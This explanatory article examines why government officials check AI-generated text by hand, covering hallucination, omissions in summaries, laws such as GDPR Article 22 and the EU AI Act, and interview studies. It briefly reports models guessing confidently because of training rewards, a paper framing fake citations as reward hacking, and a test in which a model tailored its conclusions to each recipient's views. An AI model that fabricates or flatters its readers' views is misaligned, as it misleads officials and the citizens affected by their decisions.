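# Why public officials check AI output by hand, and what the checking costs

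## What checking AI text means in a government office

Government staff use generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request, through chatbots and office assistants, mostly to draft, summarise and search. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 39 models for the German public sector, lists summarising policy documents, answering questions about legal texts and extracting topics from long reports among the common uses. Before such text goes into a letter, a decision or a record, an official normally checks it by comparing it with sources, records or what the official already knows. Officials check because the facts have to be right, somebody has to answer for the document, and the public has to be able to trust it. Checking also takes time, which the office usually bought the software to save.

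### From the request to the signature

For example, a caseworker (an official who prepares or decides individual cases) in a council's social care department might have to review the help that an 84-year-old woman receives at home. Her file has 80 pages of earlier assessments, hospital letters and notes of phone calls with her daughter. A hospital letter on page 61 mentions a fall at night. The caseworker uploads the file and asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary.

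Before the assistant writes anything, the caseworker can check that the file is complete, that every page concerns this woman, and that the request covers what the review needs. Some software reads only part of a very long file, so the caseworker can check for that too. When the summary arrives, the caseworker can read it through or compare it with the file.

Then the caseworker writes the assessment, partly from the summary. Checking the finished assessment against the file is easy to overlook but worthwhile, because an error in a working note can carry over into a document with consequences. A manager may read the assessment and countersign it. Finally, the woman and her daughter receive it and can dispute it, but this check comes late and leaves the work to the people with the most to lose.

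"Human in the loop" usually means a rule or design under which a person must review or approve what an AI system produces. The term doesn't specify at which of these points the person checks, which papers they have available, or how long they spend, so it covers both a caseworker who skims the summary for a minute and one who goes through all 80 pages.

### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Developers train the model in two stages, first to predict the text in an enormous collection and then to give useful answers. Neither stage gives the model a table of facts to consult, although the software around it may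 add a search engine or, as in the caseworker's request, a document.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and a model that saw the date only once in training, or never, can still produce something with the form of a date.

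Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. Suppose the model has to sort statements, half of them valid and half errors, by calling valid any statement to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Its rate of generating errors is, roughly, at least twice its rate of mistakes in this sorting. When facts have no pattern, the model is close to guessing as it sorts, so it must also generate errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Case files are full of facts without a pattern, such as reference numbers, dates and doses.

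The second stage of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know." But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. A caseworker does not need to know which cause applies, because a confident tone is poor evidence that a sentence is true in either case.

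Summarising a file is safer than answering from memory because the request contains the facts, but a model can still get them wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked a 2025 model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

The same request can also give different answers. Software normally picks the next token partly at random, according to the probabilities. An operator can make it always pick the most probable token, but the answers may still differ. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".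 The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds up numbers. This changes the rounding, which sometimes leads the software to pick a different token, and the texts differ from that point on.

Getting two correct names for a birthplace is harmless, but because answers vary, an office has to check each new text separately. A colleague who types the same request next week may get a summary that leaves out something different. Repeating a request can expose a guess, as the three birthdays did, but three identical answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

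### The errors an official looks for

The best-known errors are outright inventions. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three plausible titles, all wrong. Invented court cases and reports in official documents arise the same way. Inventions can also be much smaller. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated patient records, describes an AI summary that correctly reported a higher dose of a diabetes drug but invented the reason, "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

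Wrong figures and misplaced details are harder to see because they change so little of the text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, including a wrong number, a fact attached to the wrong party, a dropped "not" and events in the wrong order. The caseworker's summary might have "the daughter visits twice a week" where the file has twice a month, and that could decide how much help the council offers.

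The file won't show whether a rule in the AI's text is outdated or wrong, so the official has to know the rule or look it up. A model learns from text that developers gathered up to some date, which may include old versions of a rule as well as the current one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's chatbot for business owners, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

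A summary can also shift the meaning of its source while staying close to the facts. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took care notes on 617 older people from a London council, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described one man as "unable to access the community", but wrote that the woman in the swapped version "is able to manage her daily activities" despite her mobility and memory problems. In another pair, it wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "health complications". Someone who read only the woman's summary would notice nothing odd. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences, and both models date from 2024, so the study shows that this can happen with real case notes, but not how often it happens with current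 models.

The summaries in Rickman's pairs differed mostly in what they left out. Rickman searched 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms that the original notes did not contain and found 18 cases. The search would have missed an invented visit or date, but it suggests that the models mainly went wrong by leaving things out. The pattern is similar in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

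### Why a missing fact is hard to find

If a summary invents a fall, the caseworker can look for it in the file, but if it leaves out the real fall on page 61, there is no sentence to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can challenge a written item but has to think of a missing one first. They planted both kinds of error in answer keys, and AI models reviewing the keys caught the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions.

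Fox and colleagues also found that AI reviewers of clinical notes detected added or altered facts more reliably than omissions. They gave the reviewers flawed and intact versions of the same note and measured how often the flawed version got the lower score, counting a tie as half. The rate was between 79% and 94% for added or altered facts, depending on how they set up the reviewer, and between 50% and 63% for omissions. Random guessing would give 50%.

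The evidence so far does not show that people have the same weakness. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of them faulty. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in such a test caught a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of false statements. A sample of 20 doctors and four errors is small, but the result is still a reason not to rely on human readers to catch either kind of error.

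The AI reviewers did better when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking them whether anything was missing. Even so, the better of two versions flagged only 37% of the notes that had an omission. A caseworker can work the same way, by listing what the review needs and then looking for each item in the summary. The list has to come from the file, because a list drawn up from the summary will leave out whatever the summary left out.

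### Four levels of checking

"I checked it" can describe very different amounts of work. The lightest check is reading for sense, where the caseworker reads the summary and asks whether it is consistent and fits what they know of the woman. This takes a minute or two and is enough to find contradictions and absurdities, but not a plausible wrong date. The caseworker will notice that the summary leaves out the fall only if they happen to remember it.

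The next level of checking is to compare the summary with the source file, which a caseworker can do in two directions. Looking up each of the summary's statements in the file exposes inventions and wrong figures. The effort depends on the length of the summary, and page references reduce it a good deal. Reading through the file and checking it against the summary exposes omissions, but the effort then depends on the length of the file. Officials want summaries because files are long, so a busy official probably drops this second check.

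A caseworker can also redo the work by reading all 80 pages, writing a summary without looking at the machine's, and comparing the two. Caseworkers find more errors at this level of checking than at any other, but they lose all the time the machine saved. It makes more sense for a sample of cases than for every case.

The fourth level is sign-off by a second person, usually a manager. This adds most when the manager opens the file and compares the assessment with it afresh, because someone who reads only the finished assessment can tell only whether it makes sense.

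### The older rule of "four eyes"

Government offices relied on a second person to check work long before they had chatbots. The ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, describes the principle as an arrangement in which no employee can both commit and conceal a fraud or an error in the normal course of work. Germany's 2004 *Federal Government Directive Concerning the Prevention of Corruption in the Federal Administration* includes a version called the "principle of greater scrutiny", under which several staff members or units take part in an operation or check it. The European Commission's *Split responsibilities for preparation and awarding phases* recommends a similar separation for public contracts, in which the people who prepare a tender do not also award it. It adds that small authorities may lack the staff for this, and that for very complex projects the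 cost can exceed the benefit.

The State Audit Office of Hungary explains in *‘Four-eyes principle’ reviews* that its reviews can filter out errors of form and content only if staff document everything they do, so that the reviewer can see what each result is based on. A summary alone from an AI assistant doesn't give the reviewer that record.

An AI model does not count as one of the two reviewers, because the rule depends on two people who can each notice problems and answer for the result. When an AI assistant drafts a text and one caseworker approves it, only one person has checked it.

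### Who checks whom

Some officials reverse the roles described so far by writing the text themselves and then asking a chatbot to look for mistakes, gaps or unclear passages. Some of them call the chatbot a "second eye", though "second reader" is more exact.

When a caseworker checks an AI draft, any error they miss goes into the assessment. If the chatbot checks the caseworker's own draft instead, a missed error leaves the draft no worse than before. But the chatbot may suggest bad corrections, and the caseworker may accept them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The caseworker may also read their own draft less carefully because the chatbot will see it next.

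People's work also contains errors and omissions that a checker could find. Clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* rated the AI summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less of what mattered. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found that every note differed materially from its transcript. AI models did the audit to a strict standard and no person confirmed the count, so it is best read as an upper limit. Tests of AI reviewers suggest that an AI second reader would be fairly good at spotting a figure that contradicts the file, and much worse at noticing that an account leaves out page 61.

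### Why a public office is different

Private firms also check AI text, and they can be sued over it. But the woman in the example cannot switch to another council if she distrusts this one, as a firm's customer usually could. The council has legal duties towards her as an individual, and she can appeal. Its file is also a public record that the next caseworker will build on.

Accountability means that a named official or body must explain a decision or document and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues treat it as one of the values that set government apart, along with openness to public scrutiny and the duty to give reasons that a person can contest. They explain that general-purpose models strain accountability because the developer, the supplier and the agency each control only part of the system. Yet one caseworker, who had no part in building the model, signs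 the assessment. If the daughter asks why the council stopped the night visits, the caseworker can tell her that the summary left out the fall, which explains the mistake but gives her no reason for the decision.

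## What laws and official guidance require

A caseworker who signs a care assessment works under two sets of rules. Laws on data protection and AI bind the council as an organisation, while staff guidance covers what the caseworker should do with a chatbot's text. Both are good evidence of what governments have told officials to do, but not of what officials actually do. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), noted in a draft impact assessment that organisations apply the rule on human involvement inconsistently, and surveys of officials find low awareness of staff guidance.

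The main legal duties start at different times, and the EU moved some of the dates in July 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Decisions about people without real human involvement | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The same subject, after the UK's 2025 reform | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act Article 50(4) | Labels on AI text about matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
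| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as asylum; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the restrictions also apply when a person merely rubber-stamps the result. Regulators have advised that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely.

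The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reports that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appears to drop the change. The Council was still revising that law in a draft of May 2026.

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency can now leave many significant decisions to a machine if it informs the person and lets them make their case, contest the decision and have a human step in. If the decision uses health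 information or other sensitive data, the agency still needs the person's explicit consent, or else a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest. The woman's care file contains health information, so the council would have to meet one of these conditions before it let a machine decide on her care.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can narrow its meaning by regulation. The test for the intelligence services is weaker, because a decision does not count as "entirely automated" if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

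In a consultation draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says the reviewer should understand the system's limits, have the authority to change the outcome, and take into account the data behind the decision. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. The ICO rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute for this review, because the decisions nobody checked would still have no human involvement. An office can therefore use dip sampling (checking a small share of outputs after the fact) to estimate how often its system goes wrong, but the decisions remain automated. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

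These rules apply only indirectly to an AI assistant that summarises 80 pages, because the caseworker still makes the decision. In a comparable example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. But a caseworker who reads only the summary does not see the fall on page 61, and so has arguably not taken the relevant data into account. The same question arises for AI summaries of UK asylum cases, on which lawyers have written an opinion.

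### Oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits or examine asylum claims. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment or improve work a person has already finished, provided they do not profile people. An assistant that summarises files, or a chatbot that reviews an official's draft, may therefore fall outside the rules on human oversight.

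*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of the systems it covers to make effective oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 sets no general requirement that a person look at each output, and no standard for how many errors overseers should catch.

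When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, similar to the older "four eyes" rule. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate.

Article 26 requires agencies that deploy AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). The article does not list time, although an official could argue that support includes enough time to do the checking.

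Public bodies do not have to comply with either article yet. Both were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July, before the old deadline. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

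The same law weakened Article 4, which already applies. The article used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now have to take measures to support that knowledge, a duty they can meet more easily with a short course.

### Check the text or label it

Under Article 50(4), which the July amendments did not postpone, a public body must disclose when AI produced text that it publishes to inform people about a matter of public interest. Disclosure is not required if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

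Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, a review is sufficient only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy on paper, or approving a text at a glance does not count. Neither does automated review, so an agency cannot qualify for the exception by using a second chatbot. The exception lapses if staff have an AI system rework the substance after sign-off. A press officer who asks a chatbot to shorten an approved notice would be wise to have it reviewed again.

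A weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated public safety warning, which needs no label if an official approves it under the responsibility of a civil protection agency. The agency should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

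This gives an agency a practical reason to check, since a proper review lets it publish without the label. But the article covers only text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read, which excludes letters to individuals, internal documents and the care assessment. Of the rules described here, this one comes with the clearest account of what a check involves, though it does not apply to most of what caseworkers write.

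### What governments tell their staff

Staff guidance covers everyday uses that these laws mostly don't. Massachusetts lets state employees choose whether to use its version of ChatGPT. *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* tells those who do that they must "always review and verify" both what they put in and what comes out before using it in official work. It adds that "you remain responsible for the final result."

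Digital.govt.nz's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* goes further. In its example, a New Zealand official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a government website. The official checks the agency's policy, tells their manager, and asks a colleague to review the summary. Before publishing, the official double-checks that the summary is accurate and culturally appropriate, and looks for omissions to ensure that "no key context is missing". Readers can also check the summary against its source, which is public and linked from the web page. That makes the example an easier case than a summary of a care file, which nobody outside the council can check in this way.

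The UK government's AI Playbook (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". AlgorithmWatch, a group that researches and campaigns on the use of algorithms, quotes both phrases in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a critique of such guidance. The group also looked at Germany and Switzerland. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps it can give to AI while keeping results traceable. The Swiss government's AI competence network expects officials to be able to justify "at all times" any decision based on AI results.

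US federal rules leave much of the detail to individual agencies. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies to write their own policies on generative AI. It also told them to ensure human oversight and accountability where AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Australia's 2023 interim guidance on public chatbots emphasized individual responsibility more, advising staff that they should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. Since September 2024, Australian agencies have also had to name officials accountable for carrying out the government's AI policy.

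This guidance works only if officials recognise when they are using AI for work. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots as minister.

### Who answers for a mistake

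The laws place most of the responsibility on organisations. Data protection law places it on the body that decides how and why to use personal data, which in the example is the council. The AI Act makes the supplier responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the agency responsible for appointing suitable people to oversee it. Under Article 50(4), a person or an organisation can hold editorial responsibility.

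Staff guidance puts more of the burden on the individual user, most plainly in Massachusetts. In New Zealand, the burden is shared. The manager knows about the AI use, a colleague reviews the text, and the agency sets up processes to audit how staff use AI. In both places, the official can check the text but cannot inspect the model or renegotiate the contract with the supplier.

That gives an official a reason to check even if errors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in fifty contains a serious error and that a check takes ten minutes and always finds it. Catching each error then takes more than eight hours of staff time. A manager might accept the risk for routine notes and put the time into other cases. The caseworker has more reason to check, because a bad summary would go out under their name, while the time saved by not checking would mostly go to clearing the queue.

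Making somebody responsible for checking AI output is weak protection where deadlines are tight and nobody can see the checking, because that person may be tempted to skip it. An assessment that a caseworker signed after ten minutes with the file looks the same as one they signed straight away. Massachusetts logs basic activity on its assistant, but such a log would not show whether anyone opened the source document. The state also presents the assistant as a way to spend less time on repetitive tasks, but sets aside no time for the verification it requires.

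### "Check" without a method

AlgorithmWatch's main objection is that governments tell officials to review AI output without explaining how. The group is especially concerned about policy advice, where a text can be accurate and still steer the reader. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch published after its critique, gives the example of asking a chatbot how best to reduce traffic congestion. One answer recommends charging drivers because that is efficient, while another recommends more public transport because that serves all income groups. An official who checked the facts could approve either answer without noticing that it assumes a particular meaning of "best".

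AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with the kind of prompts it expects officials to write. In one, a model had to answer emails from two German politicians' offices and assess whether the evidence favoured strong AI regulation. Its reply to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its reply to the centre-right office was that the evidence favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence. Each email stated the sender's own worries and the prompt asked the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which makes the difference less surprising. Still, the test shows a model adapting its answer to the views it is given, and an official could easily trigger this by writing "my minister is sceptical of this".

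In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a Zurich research institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. This difference is harder to justify, because many people would find the argument more convincing from a former opponent. AlgorithmWatch found other cases in which changing the source made no difference, and it does not estimate how common the effect is.

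Helming and Marsh's principles for staff say that officials should treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make, and must show how they challenged or accepted those choices. They also say that teams should discuss their experiences regularly and update their guidance.

In practice, a team first decides whether the chatbot could influence the substance of a decision. If it could, the team names an owner and a second person to check the work. The owner does the work and is responsible for whatever they accept from the chatbot. They vary the prompts, consult sources or experts outside the chatbot, and keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and what other framings they considered. The second person reads the record and can send the work back.

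In the worked example, an official lists the main groups affected by congestion before opening the chatbot, then marks everything added afterwards. This takes little effort and lets the manager see which ideas were added after the chatbot was opened.

Helming and Marsh want managers to plan time for these checks, a step the Massachusetts FAQ does not include. But they report no test of how long the procedure takes or whether it improves the advice. AlgorithmWatch expects critics to object that safeguards add work to already bureaucratic jobs, and answers that some friction is part of democracy. That reply is fair for a ministerial brief that may shape national policy, but less convincing for an official who handles dozens of routine letters a day. The guidelines do not require the full procedure for every chatbot prompt.

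### The case for professional judgement

There are good reasons to let the people who do the work decide how to check AI output. A social worker knows that a night-time fall matters more than a misspelt street name, and a rule that required checking every statement equally would waste their attention. Tasks also differ too much for one procedure. Figures copied into a table need to be compared with the source, while a policy brief needs other points of view. Detailed instructions can also become outdated quickly, and Helming and Marsh warn that their own examples may not fit newer systems that carry out tasks with less prompting.

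The law gives organisations some freedom in how they check AI output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties oversight to each system's risk and context, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The European Commission lets organisations rely on their existing professional standards to show that they have reviewed a text. Helming and Marsh concede that no single technique "can be mandated". AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or merely creates paperwork.

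However, automation bias affects the same judgement that officials rely on to catch errors, so an official who trusts a summary too much will also judge that it needs little checking. Controlled experiments can test whether reviewers catch errors in practice.

An agency can limit this weakness by specifying what officials must check and letting them decide how. For care assessments, a council could require the caseworker to check every date, dose and figure against the file, look for anything important the summary left out, and note which pages they read. The caseworker would still decide what is important, and the manager who countersigns would know how much of the file the caseworker had read.

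## What officials say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have mostly used interviews to learn why officials check AI text, and surveys to learn how common AI use and the worries about it are. An interviewer can ask a project manager what might go wrong with a summary and follow up on the answer, but 31 such interviews can't show how many officials share the worry. Surveys of thousands of people can produce a percentage, without explaining what those who ticked "agree" had in mind. Neither method involves watching officials check, and officials have a reason to say "I always read it through" because their employers' rules call for that answer.

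### Whom the researchers interviewed

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of eight administrations for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The eight included the city of Copenhagen, Norway's labour and welfare agency, Italy's social security institute and a German federal ministry. Two researchers held 31 interviews, averaging about 35 minutes each, between March and November 2025. The team then discussed its preliminary findings in two online workshops, one with public officials and one with government staff who work on AI and data.

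Most of the interviewees manage or build such systems, and none is listed as a caseworker. They were nine project managers, eight senior managers, six IT specialists, five data scientists, two policy officers and a professor. The interviewers had prepared questions about tools, concerns and internal guidelines, but none about checking. It came up anyway, which suggests that it was on people's minds. The lack of prepared questions also helps to explain why Mikalef and colleagues give few details of how anyone checks. Their main finding on checking is that officials treat AI outputs as material that needs "interpretation, checking and oversight", rather than as authoritative. Interviewees saw errors as part of how the technology works, and were especially doubtful about its handling of nuance and context.

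Two other teams interviewed people closer to policy and to local services. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies between November 2024 and January 2025 for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals in the UK in summer 2025, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. All three teams asked people to suggest further interviewees, which tends to reach people already interested in AI.

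The interviewees gave six reasons for checking: factual accuracy, missing local context, personal accountability, legal exposure, citizens' trust and protecting their own skills. None of the research teams groups the reasons this way, and interviewees often gave several at once. The distinctions matter because the reasons call for different kinds of checking, and only some depend on how often models make mistakes.

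### Correct facts

The most obvious reason to check AI output is that it may be wrong. A participant told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker who used Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, "the right care plan might not have been provided".

This is a single case, told second-hand, and the account doesn't explain what the summary got wrong or whether the social worker compared it with the assessment or remembered what the assessment contained. If the summary was as far off as the participant suggests, reading it for sense would have been enough to catch the problem. The story is good evidence that even a quick read is worth doing, but not that it is sufficient. Such stories also cover only errors that somebody caught. Lyu and colleagues heard that councils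 rarely discuss error rates, rework or near misses when they judge their AI tools, so there is no count of errors to compare with the story.

The Australian interviewees pointed out that a reviewer has to know the subject to notice a false answer. One worried that staff would defer to the tool, thinking "maybe it knows something that I don't". Checking for correctness therefore works worst when officials turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject themselves. They can still look things up, but they may not know which statements to doubt.

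Few interviewees described a method for checking AI output. Hart and colleagues report one exception. For public consultations, some agencies summarise the submissions both by hand and with AI and then assess how similar the results are, which amounts to redoing the work.

### Missing local context

An accurate summary can still mislead because the reader needs information it doesn't contain. One participant in *Fault Lines* did not want AI to make decisions that call for an "understanding of people's scenarios". Another, who works with families of children with special needs, said that parents fear "the nuance of their child will be lost" and that support plans will start to look alike. The law requires these plans to fit the individual child, so a plan could be correct but too general to meet that requirement.

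Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, examined the problem with records instead of interviews. They worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that draws up a plan for each family, with activities such as learning to control anger. The agency wanted to know whether a model could pick out the notes that show a family working on its plan. Because the notes are sensitive, the team used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The model first summarized each note, then used the summary to answer yes or no on whether the family had made progress on a given activity. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes, from 100 families, by hand and asked two agency staff members about unclear ones.

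The model's labels matched the researcher's on 80% of the notes in the shortest cases and on about 73% in the longer ones. Labels assigned at random would also match on many notes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for cases lasting roughly eight to thirteen months, and 0.47 for longer cases. The model's most common mistake was labeling notes as showing progress when there was none. It did this for 27% of the notes without progress in the shortest cases and for 47% in the eight-to-thirteen-month group.

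Some errors came from local terminology. One note recorded that a hospital, named only by its acronym, had put a woman "on a Form 1", a term from mental health care. The model did not recognise this as use of mental health services. It also interpreted phrases such as "safety plan" in their everyday sense, so it counted notes that mentioned safety in general. A glossary would probably prevent many such mistakes. Other errors arose because the researchers had removed names to protect privacy, which made it hard for the model to identify which parent had done what.

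Other notes had no agreed answer. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents to work with a family mediator on custody and visits. The parents kept quarrelling, and the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating. The agency's staff thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, but they also thought caseworkers often go beyond their formal duties to build a relationship with a family. A better model can't give the right answer for such notes until the agency decides what counts as work on the plan.

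Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the version tested is tiny by current standards, so its error rates are weak evidence about the assistants officials use now. The model was also sorting notes, not summarising a file for a decision. The difficulties with unwritten local knowledge are likely to last longer than the error rates. They are a reason to have the caseworker who knows the family check the summary, even if a central team could compare its dates and figures with the file just as well.

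### Personal accountability

Many of the laws Australian public servants work under require a specific accountable officer to make a decision, and software can't be that officer. One interviewee asked Hart and colleagues, "How will this mosaic of obligations be delegated away to generative AI?"

Several of the Australians had Robodebt in mind, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A public inquiry later exposed its failures. One interviewee thought most of the problems were human, and that the officials' obligations "were already in place and not taken seriously". The scheme went ahead even though officials had clear duties, so it is risky to rely on accountability alone.

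Many officials are also unsure who is accountable. In a November 2023 survey of UK public service workers, reported in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024), 53% of those who used generative AI said they understood who is held accountable for what it produces. Participants in the *Fault Lines* interviews described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the power or ability to do anything about it.

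Officials are accountable for their decisions, which gives them a reason to check AI output even when it contains no errors. A caseworker who has read only a flawless summary of the 84-year-old woman's file can't tell the woman's daughter much about what the hospital letters contain. The caseworker needs to have read the main evidence to answer for the decision.

Officials routinely sign documents without checking every figure that colleagues have supplied, so accountability doesn't require a line-by-line check. But a colleague can explain where a figure came from and can face consequences for inventing it. When an official relies on an AI system instead, nobody else in the office answers for that part of the work.

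### Legal exposure

Officials also worry about what a court or regulator might do. According to Mikalef and colleagues, administrations hesitate to move from pilots to regular use partly because they fear liability for hallucinations, biased outputs and results they can't explain. A senior manager recalled that at first nobody knew how the GDPR applied to generative models, "so we moved very carefully". This worry overlaps with concerns about accountability but is more about the organisation than the person who signs.

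Better models would reduce the risk of liability for false text, but a law that requires a person to take part in a decision would still apply. A parliament can change that law, as the UK Parliament did when it let agencies leave more decisions to machines. Such a change weakens this reason for checking even if the models stay the same.

Much of the legal risk that interviewees described comes from what staff enter into AI tools rather than from the output. Participants in *Fault Lines* said that council staff paste sensitive case notes into public chatbots, and one reported that a council's traffic to ChatGPT came from over a thousand users a month. Any breach of data protection law happens when staff submit the notes, so checking the answer cannot undo it. A council that presents human review as its legal safeguard may therefore be addressing the smaller of the two risks.

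### Citizens' trust

An IT specialist in one administration told Mikalef and colleagues that, to keep citizens' trust, it makes clear to the public that "humans always review AI outputs". This is one person's account, so it doesn't show that all eight administrations make this promise or that any of them keeps it.

If an office tells the public that staff review its AI output, but they approve most texts at a glance, the promise is misleading, and one published error could reveal that. The office therefore has to review the texts carefully or promise less, for example by saying that staff check every decision letter and a sample of the rest.

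Besides checking output, officials can protect trust by limiting where they use AI. Many of the Australian interviewees preferred, at least for now, to use generative AI for internal administration and not for public-facing work. Those from agencies that serve clients directly were generally the most cautious.

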